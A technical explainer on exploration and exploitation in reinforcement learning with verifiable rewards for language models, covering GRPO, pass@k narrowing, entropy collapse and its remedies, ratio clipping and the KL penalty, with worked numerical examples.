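# Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning for language models, and how exploration signals are chosen

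## What exploring and exploiting mean for a language model in training

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the rewards that its own actions bring. At each step, the system can exploit, which means repeating whatever has earned the most reward so far, or explore, which means trying something whose reward is still unknown. Exploring usually earns less reward in the short run, but without it the system cannot find out whether a better option exists. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1930s, and it appears in everyday problems such as placing advertisements on a website. It now also matters for large language models, because developers use reinforcement learning to make them better at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result.

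### The slot-machine problem

The simplest version of the dilemma is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes it as a balance between staying with the option that has the best record and trying new options that may turn out better. In the basic model in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and collects a reward drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The algorithm does not know these distributions, and in each round it learns only about the arm it picked.

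Pure exploitation can fail even in a simple case. Suppose arm A pays out half the time and arm B pays out 80% of the time. A greedy algorithm tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, A pays on its first try and B does not. A's average then stays above zero while B's stays at zero, so the algorithm never plays B again and never gets the data that would correct its mistake.

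*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) covers two standard remedies. An ε-greedy algorithm picks an arm at random in a small fraction ε of the rounds. An optimistic algorithm adds a margin to each arm's average, which is larger for arms it has tried less, and plays the arm with the highest total. Random picks are spread evenly over good and bad arms, whereas the margin directs exploration toward the arms the algorithm has tried least. Most methods proposed for language models try to recover something like that margin in a setting where nobody can list the arms.

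### From slot machines to language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The base model is the same model before the run begins. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the classical terms to this process: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the full response. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that many implementations treat the whole response as one action. In that simplified view, every prompt is a separate bandit problem and every possible response is an arm.

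One training step runs as follows. The policy samples several complete responses, or rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. A verifier, which is a program such as an answer checker or a test suite, gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is not. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters, and the next step begins with the adjusted policy. The name for this procedure is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write its objective as the expected reward:

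J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the training prompts and y drawn from π(· | x)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, π the policy they define, x a prompt, y a rollout, and r the verifier's output, 0 or 1. To raise J, the optimiser takes the direction in θ that makes a rollout more probable, multiplies it by a score for that rollout, and moves θ along the result. A positive score makes the rollout more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

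In this loop, the model explores during sampling, since rollouts for the same prompt differ by chance, and exploits during the update, which moves probability towards the rollouts that worked.

### From rewards to updates

The score in the update is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than some baseline. Older algorithms such as PPO train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward. The advantage of rollout i is

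A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the rollout receives the same value. A decisive step and a useless detour in the same correct solution therefore earn equal credit. The full GRPO objective also contains clipping and a KL penalty, two brakes on how far the policy can move.

Take a group of eight rollouts with one success. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The success gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. (Code that divides by seven rather than eight when it computes the standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives this pattern:

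| Successes in the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

A rare success is thus weighted much more heavily than a common one, which resembles a built-in reward for exploring, but GRPO can amplify a rare success only after sampling one by chance. When all eight rollouts fail, as in the first row, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt supplies no reward gradient. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that such a group does not reinforce the wrong answers. It does not discourage them either, so the compute used to produce the rollouts is wasted.

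### Why chance is a weak explorer

If the policy produces a correct solution with probability w, a group of G rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − w)^G. For w = 0.001 and G = 16, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, so training would have to visit that prompt about 63 times on average to get the first success. If a run visits each prompt ten times, about 85% of prompts this difficult will finish the run without contributing a useful update. Larger groups raise the chance of success only in proportion to the number of rollouts. With 64 rollouts per question, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, the chance per visit rises to about 6%.

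Correct solutions to long problems often have probabilities as low as 0.001. For example, a solution that depends on ten successive choices, each of which the policy gets right half the time, has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Yang and colleagues observe that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain, so plain sampling becomes less effective as tasks get harder. Developers can raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities and makes unusual tokens more frequent. Like ε-greedy, this adds variety everywhere, including where it only produces mistakes.

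### What differs from classical reinforcement learning

Unlike a program that learns an Atari game from scratch by making random moves, a language model starts reinforcement learning with most of what it needs, because its earlier training on text already concentrates probability on sensible responses. RLVR would not function without this prior training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of only 100 tokens, so a bandit algorithm that treated each text as an arm could not try them all even once. Yue and colleagues found that base models already produce correct answers to hard problems within 128 or 1,024 samples, which choosing tokens at random would never achieve. But the prior training also limits exploration, since the policy rarely samples responses that were improbable under the base model.

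Older exploration methods also can't be applied directly because the space is so large. Many of them keep some form of count of the situations an agent has visited and reward the agent for reaching rarely visited ones. According to *Count Counts* (2025), such methods are hard to apply to language models because responses vary in length and the number of possible actions is vast, so most approaches explore without direction.

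The timing of the reward also differs. Many games give points along the way, whereas RLVR usually gives a single reward at the end of a response that may run to thousands of tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, add that exploration in RLVR happens over whole sequences and is controlled by the sampling temperature, while classical methods attach bonuses to individual states. In one respect the language model's problem is easier than the gambler's. A slot machine pays out at random, so the gambler must play it many times to learn its value, but a deterministic verifier can establish the value of a response in one check. The values of the responses that the policy has not produced remain unknown.

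### Reliable but narrow: pass@1 and pass@k

To see whether training has widened or narrowed what a model can do, researchers look beyond its accuracy on a single try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled rollouts solves a problem. For a problem with single-try success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In practice evaluators draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer.

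The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, training might make a model reliable on problem A of a two-problem benchmark but worse on problem B. The figures for B come from an example in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026).

| | Success on A, one try | Success on B, one try | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.96 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

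Pass@1 almost triples because it includes the whole improvement on A. Pass@256 gains nothing from that improvement, since 256 tries at a success rate of 0.30 were already practically certain to include a success. It falls because of B, where the chance of at least one success in 256 tries drops from 0.92 to 0.025.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) formalizes this accounting as a theorem. In its model, a policy is a set of weights, summing to one, on solution strategies shared by all prompts. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain prompts, any update that raises pass@1 must take weight from some strategy and lower success on the prompts that depend on it. The trained model falls below the base model in pass@k at large k only if success also drops on the hardest prompts. The theorem does not apply if a single strategy is at least as good as all others on every prompt,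 because training can then improve pass@1 without lowering success on any prompt. The model also assumes that each strategy's chance of solving a given prompt stays fixed. This matters when interpreting the experiments, because the theorem does not cover training that makes the policy better at carrying out a strategy.

Experiments on mathematics show pass@1 and pass@k diverging, though less clearly than early reports suggested. Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and saw pass@1 on the training problems rise from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell. Across several model families, they found that base models overtook their trained versions once k reached the tens or hundreds. Yang then tested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one crossover was statistically significant, and only narrowly, and it was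 no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The limit on response length was part of the problem. At 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit in 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and the evaluation counted those unfinished responses as wrong.

Yang's own controlled runs nonetheless support the original observation. Four GRPO runs started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model. On 3,000 new problems, all four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. On a separate benchmark with a 32,000-token limit, the data supported a crossover for two 1.5-billion-parameter models but not for two 7-billion-parameter models.

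The losses can be small or absent. On the olympiad-level benchmark Omni-MATH, Zhou found that pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3, a drop about the size of the variation between training runs. On the easier MATH500 set, pass@256 rose slightly. Even when the total barely changes, the model may solve different problems after training. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model no longer solved 6.3% of problems after GRPO and newly solved 5.4%, although some of these benchmarks are so small that one problem changes the score by more than three points.

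*AuXSpec* (2026) is one clear counterexample. A 27-billion-parameter model trained to write formal specifications for programs outscored its starting model at every k, reaching 96.3% against 85.7% at k = 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. Narrowing is common when small open models are trained with RLVR on mathematics, but the evidence does not support treating it as a general rule.

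### Exploration proxies

Ideally, a training method would explore by spending its rollouts on the attempts most likely to improve the policy later. Nobody can measure in advance how much an attempt will help, because that depends on the results of attempts the policy has not made. Methods therefore reward or track an exploration proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the unknown value of trying something new. A term computed from the proxy and added to the reward or the advantage is called an exploration bonus.

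A proxy for exploration has to come from what the model does. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared models' intention to explore, as expressed in their written reasoning, with three proxies computed from the choices they then made. For reasoning models, this intention had zero correlation with the rarity and novelty of the choices, and only a weak positive correlation with how much new ground they covered. Even a proxy based on behaviour can rise without the attempts becoming more valuable. For example, a policy that produces gibberish scores well on many measures of novelty.

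The proxies in use fall into four families. Uncertainty signals favour places where the policy spreads its probability over many continuations or where several estimates disagree. Novelty signals give an attempt less reward the more it resembles earlier ones. Information gain scores an action by how much its result is expected to reduce uncertainty about something unknown. Verified-outcome signals give extra weight to unusual attempts based on the verifier's judgement. This ties them to correctness, but they have nothing to amplify until an attempt first succeeds.

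## Why training on success narrows what a model tries

In RLVR the policy writes its own training data, so each update also changes what the next batch of rollouts will contain. If the update raises the probability of responses that were already common, the next batch will be less varied, and the policy will have fewer chances to come across something better. Researchers often follow this process through policy entropy, the average spread of the model's next-token probabilities. At a single position in the text, the entropy is

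H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of token a and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. H is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Policy entropy is the average of H over the positions in a sample of responses. In many runs it falls towards zero soon after training starts, which researchers call entropy collapse.

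### Most of the entropy goes early

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly entropy falls during training. They trained 11 open base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math) on mathematics and coding problems. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty to hold entropy up. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in validation accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the figures were about 94% and 93%.

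Accuracy and entropy moved together so regularly that one curve fitted both:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is validation accuracy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. Because exp(0) = 1, the curve implies that accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a when the policy has no entropy left. It also implies that gains shrink as entropy falls. Lowering H from 1.0 to 0.5 nats adds 1.07a to accuracy, while lowering it from 0.5 to zero adds only 0.65a. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Switching between three training algorithms left the curve unchanged, which suggests that the ceiling depends on the model and the training data.

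The law's good fit does not show that a policy must lose entropy to improve. Cui and colleagues do not present the law as universal, and they note that other teams saw different patterns with other models or with training data from outside the policy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the question more directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and hovered around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus. The law is therefore best read as describing runs in which nobody intervenes, and b − a as the ceiling for those runs only.

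### Which updates lower entropy

The cause lies in how an update moves probability between tokens. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

Raising the logit of token a by a small amount changes the entropy at the rate −π(a) × (log π(a) + H). Since −H is the average of log π under the policy, the bracket measures how far the token's log-probability lies above the average. Entropy therefore falls when the logit of an unusually likely token goes up, and rises when the logit of an unusually rare token goes up. Adding these effects over all tokens gives the change from one update:

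ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz_a )

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. A basic policy-gradient update changes each logit by η π(a) A(a), where η is the learning rate and A(a) the token's advantage. Substituting this gives the result that Cui and colleagues use:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), π(a) A(a) )

Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when rare tokens do.

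A policy that chooses between two continuations 90% and 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Entropy falls to 0.199 if the common option earns the reward and the split moves to 95/5, but rises to 0.500 if the rare option earns it and the split moves to 80/20. The covariance formula, a first-order approximation, predicts a fall of 0.148 for the move to 95/5, close to the actual 0.127. If the rare option keeps earning the reward, entropy rises only until the two options are equally likely, at 0.693, then falls as the formerly rare option becomes dominant.

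In practice, the likely options succeed more often. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was largest at the start, when entropy fell fastest. Their explanation is that a pretrained model's confidence is already fairly well calibrated, so the responses to which it gives high probability tend to be correct. The covariance was also higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, so much of the narrowing comes from problems that the policy could already solve.

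### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

A very small share of tokens accounts for much of the effect. For each token, Cui and colleagues multiplied two differences: its log-probability minus the batch average, and its advantage minus the batch average. In the first training step of the 7-billion-parameter model, this product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.654 over the top 0.02%. They designed two remedies that act only on such tokens:

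- Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with a high product, about two in every 10,000 tokens overall, and leaves them out of the update.
- KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest products, the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and adds a KL penalty that keeps their probabilities close to what they were when the policy sampled them.

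The comparison included plain GRPO and clip-higher, the DAPO change that lets rare tokens gain probability faster. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
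| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

After entropy levelled off under plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The larger model gained more, mostly on the hardest competitions. On the easier MATH-500 set, KL-Cov scored 84.6 and GRPO scored 84.2. On AIME 2024, clip-higher alone came within about a point of KL-Cov. Cui and colleagues also found no relationship between a setting's entropy level and its accuracy, and left open whether an ideal entropy level exists. Their scores measure accuracy on single attempts, so they do not show whether the remedies increased the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts.

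### What the covariance account leaves out

The covariance formula gives the right direction but predicts individual changes in entropy badly. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, object that it assumes the same entropy across the different prompts in a batch. Real batches mix positions where the model is nearly certain with positions where it is undecided, so a probability of 0.4 can be low at one position and high at another. Their formula uses the entropy H at each token's own position and counts a token as likely when its probability exceeds exp(−H). In the 90/10 example, that threshold is 0.72. During GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in entropy, compared with 0.08 for the covariance estimates.

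The corrected formula also makes clear that failures affect entropy as much as successes do:

| | Token in a correct response | Token in an incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Rare token | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Penalizing a mistake the model made with high probability shifts probability to alternatives, but penalizing an unlikely mistake shifts it mostly back to tokens that were already likely. The size of each effect depends on the token's advantage, its probability, the entropy at that position and whether the algorithm's clipping rule blocks the update. Entropy collapsed rapidly when Hao and colleagues trained only on correct responses, but stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones.

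Jin and colleagues likewise identified tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse, and they could control entropy by changing the weight of those tokens in the update. They also traced the collapse to three features of the training set-up, including the clipping thresholds and the number of updates per batch of rollouts. After the first update, the remaining rollouts in a batch are "off-policy", meaning that they come from a slightly outdated policy. Going from one update per batch to four made entropy fall faster and raised rewards on the training problems, but average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one point and pass@64 fell.

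The third feature is the diversity of the training problems. Smaller and more uniform sets generally led to lower entropy. However, a model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on 17,000, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would not notice the difference in entropy. Training also raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and shrank the gap between them, so the model became more confident, but its confidence was a weaker indicator of whether a response was correct.

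### How the loss spreads to unsolved problems

Both derivations treat the logits in each context as separate parameters. In a real network, the same parameters produce every response, so an update on one problem also changes the policy's responses to others. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) measured this side effect by treating a training run as a long series of attempts. If the policy samples 16 rollouts per problem in each pass through the data, ten passes give 160 attempts at each problem. They compared the attempts made during training with the same number of samples from the unchanged base model, using one Llama and one Qwen model of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

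At first the training run solved new problems faster than the base model, but it later slowed down and ended up solving fewer problems with the same number of attempts. It also produced fewer distinct final answers, even on problems it had never solved.

That last finding is hard to explain if training on one problem does not affect the others. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, so the policy should have kept behaving like the base model on the problems it had not solved. The KL penalty in these runs should also have preserved variety, because it pulls the policy back towards the base model. Song and colleagues conclude that the policy's answers became less varied on the problems it solved, and that this loss of variety carried over to the rest. The comparison is not exact, because the training run and the base model left different sets of problems unsolved. Still,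 the lower count of solved problems suggests that the lost variety included useful attempts. Because the base model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, the researchers could then reward rarely seen answers directly.

Yang found a similar loss in the controlled GRPO runs described earlier, which cut the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4. Training the same base model to imitate reference solutions (supervised fine-tuning) reduced that number to 8.6. At k = 4,096, the fine-tuned model solved 24 more of the 3,000 problems than the base model, while the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer.

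### Does RLVR find new solutions or sharpen old ones?

These losses contribute to a larger dispute about whether RLVR only sharpens the base model, making solutions it could already find more frequent, or can also discover solutions that were out of reach. The difference is one of degree, because softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero. In practice, the test is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails with the same large number of attempts, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states explicitly.

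Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake trained ones at large k, and they also looked for direct evidence of sharpening. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@k above the base model's. Lower entropy explained only part of the narrowing. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

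ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, reached the opposite conclusion. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), its developers argued that most experiments stop after a few hundred steps, too early for new abilities to appear. They reported that long training over varied domains widened the set of problems the model could solve. According to *AuXSpec*, they found that this effect was greatest where the starting model was weak.

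Yang later tested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each. Its pass@1 was 11 points higher than the base model's, but its pass@128 was 2 points lower. The trained model never solved 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. Based on the totals, it solved about 11 that the base model never did.

On the lost problems, the model usually failed by settling on one wrong answer. In an earlier evaluation with a shorter response limit, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each, so bad luck in sampling does not explain the failures. For nine of these problems, Yang gave the model the opening of a correct solution from the base model. Even with the first 4,096 tokens provided, only 17% of its attempts succeeded. How hard a problem was for the base model did not determine whether it was lost. The base model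 solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but ProRL's model solved one 105 times and the other never.

Longer training does not by itself solve the problem of narrowing. *BroRL* (2025) reports an attempt to push ProRL's training past its plateau. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the mathematics score was 62.08 after 225 further steps and 62.02 after 535. With 512 rollouts per prompt, scores rose steadily and ended higher after less computing time. In *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of problems that base models fail, one RL-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 9 of the 115 problems its base model had missed, and another with 7 billion parameters solved 21 of 99. These counts somewhat overstate how many problems became solvable through training, because a base model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 36% chance of failing 1,024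 times in a row.

The newest evidence for sharpening comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the improvement on its own. The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning once a few tokens were chosen for it. But making its favoured responses even more likely, which is sharpening in the literal sense, brought no consistent gain on these problems.

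With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. It is thus possible to keep most of the gain in accuracy and much of the base model's variety, although the mixture has to run both models at every token.

The evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new solutions is strongest where the starting model is weak. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a controlled task with five levels of difficulty. On the hardest problems, the pretrained model found almost no complete solutions in 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model solved them reliably within 16. *PRISM* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model steadily improved on coding prompts where its pass rate had been zero before reinforcement learning. The *AuXSpec* result in the previous section also supports this.

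*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws on both views, proposing that RLVR makes a model more reliable at sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model then combines them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of a full solution is about one in a million, and even with 1,024 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.1%. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the chance of a full solution rises to 12%, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 87%. The base model could already do every step, but it would almost never produce the full solution in a realistic number of attempts.

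Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why a model can learn to solve new problems without raising its overall score. If one of eight rollouts solves a problem, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and 256 attempts at that rate are practically certain to include a success. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

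They then updated the policy only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would have learned nothing from these groups, so their method gave every failed rollout a negative reward, which made the sampled mistakes less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. When they trained on problems the policy already solved more often, pass@256 could fall, and the declines could grow with the solve rate.

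## How training protects behaviour that already works

Every update that makes a new solution more likely also changes the parameters that produce the old ones, so developers restrict how far the policy can move. Clipping restricts the change from one batch of rollouts, and a KL penalty restricts the distance from a reference model. Both restrict rare responses more than common ones, so the added stability comes with some loss of exploration.

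### Clipping

Generating rollouts is slow, so GRPO usually makes several updates on each batch, and all but the first are off-policy. To track how far the policy has moved, the algorithm computes for each token the ratio

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that produced the batch and π_new is the policy after the updates so far. The clipped objective for that token, the same as in PPO, is

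min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here A is the advantage, ε is usually 0.2, and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. If A is positive, the objective stops growing when ρ reaches 1.2, and the token contributes no further gradient. If A is negative, the same happens when ρ falls to 0.8. The minimum preserves the gradient when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if a token in a correct response has halved in probability, its full gradient still acts to raise that probability. Updates to other tokens can still carry a ratio past these limits.

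In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues report that usually fewer than 1% of tokens reach the limits during GRPO training. Removing the limits can still destabilize training. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without clipping, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps. About 50 steps later, its gradients exploded and accuracy fell steeply.

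### Why rare tokens reach the limit first

Because the limit applies to a ratio, the room for change depends on the token's old probability:

| Old probability | Upper limit with ε = 0.2 | Upper limit with ε = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | none (1.08) | none (1.15) |

A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, while one at 0.01 stops at 0.012. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of the same name, reports that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Its remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 but leaves the lower limit at 0.2, because loosening that one would let training push rare tokens to zero.

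The change is small in a single batch, but it compounds. If a token starts at 0.01 and gains as much as the limit allows each time, it needs 22 batches to pass 0.5 with a limit of 0.2, and 16 with a limit of 0.28. *DAPO* added changes one after another to a 32-billion-parameter model. Clip-higher raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38, and all the changes together raised it from 30 to 50. Cui and colleagues measured a larger gain from clip-higher in the previous section's comparison.

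Even an upper clipping limit of 0.28 lets a rare token's probability rise only slightly in one batch. *BandPO* (2026) calculates that a token with a probability of 0.08 could gain 0.4 in one batch only if the limit were about 5, and proposes limits that depend on each token's probability. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that clipping at 0.28 most often blocked in correct responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. The list includes "Wait", "Instead" and "Since", which can open a new line of reasoning, but also routine tokens such as digits, brackets and "the".

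Another option is to cap the ratio without discarding the token. In the CISPO method, as *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes it, a token beyond the limit keeps its gradient, multiplied by the capped ratio. However, Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that once an algorithm caps or clips the ratios, adding the same constant to every reward changes the gradient. Subtracting the group's average reward, which is normally harmless, can then bias the update.

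Clipping also contributes to entropy collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by assigning rewards at random, so that the reward favours no response. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell.

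### The KL penalty and its optimum

Clipping compares the policy with its own recent past, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty compares it with a reference model, typically, as Lambert explains, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

E[ r(y) ] − β × KL( π || π_ref )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over responses y drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree.

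This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives step by step. For a single prompt, set the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

r(y) − β × ( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

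where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

With a reward of 1 for a correct response and β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(10), or about 22,000. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million.

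| Probability of a correct response in the reference model | Optimum with β = 0.1 | Optimum with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

The probability that the reference model already gives to correct responses, called its coverage, limits what training can find. Lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, raises this limit in theory, but the formula describes the result of perfect optimisation. In practice, a policy that produces a correct response once in a million attempts must still sample that response before any update can reinforce it.

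The formula also implies that training should preserve variety among correct responses. If the reference model is ten times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, so is the optimal policy. Actual training runs may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the model cannot represent the optimum exactly, optimisation drifts towards policies that repeat a few correct outputs, because these are easy for a language model to learn. It illustrates this prediction only on a toy model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward objective itself. The KL term only counteracts this pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully.

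### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

Many recent recipes leave the penalty out. *DAPO* does so because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it started. The penalty was also more necessary in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a learned model assigns the rewards and a policy that strays too far can exploit its errors. It is less necessary with an answer checker, which makes fewer errors.

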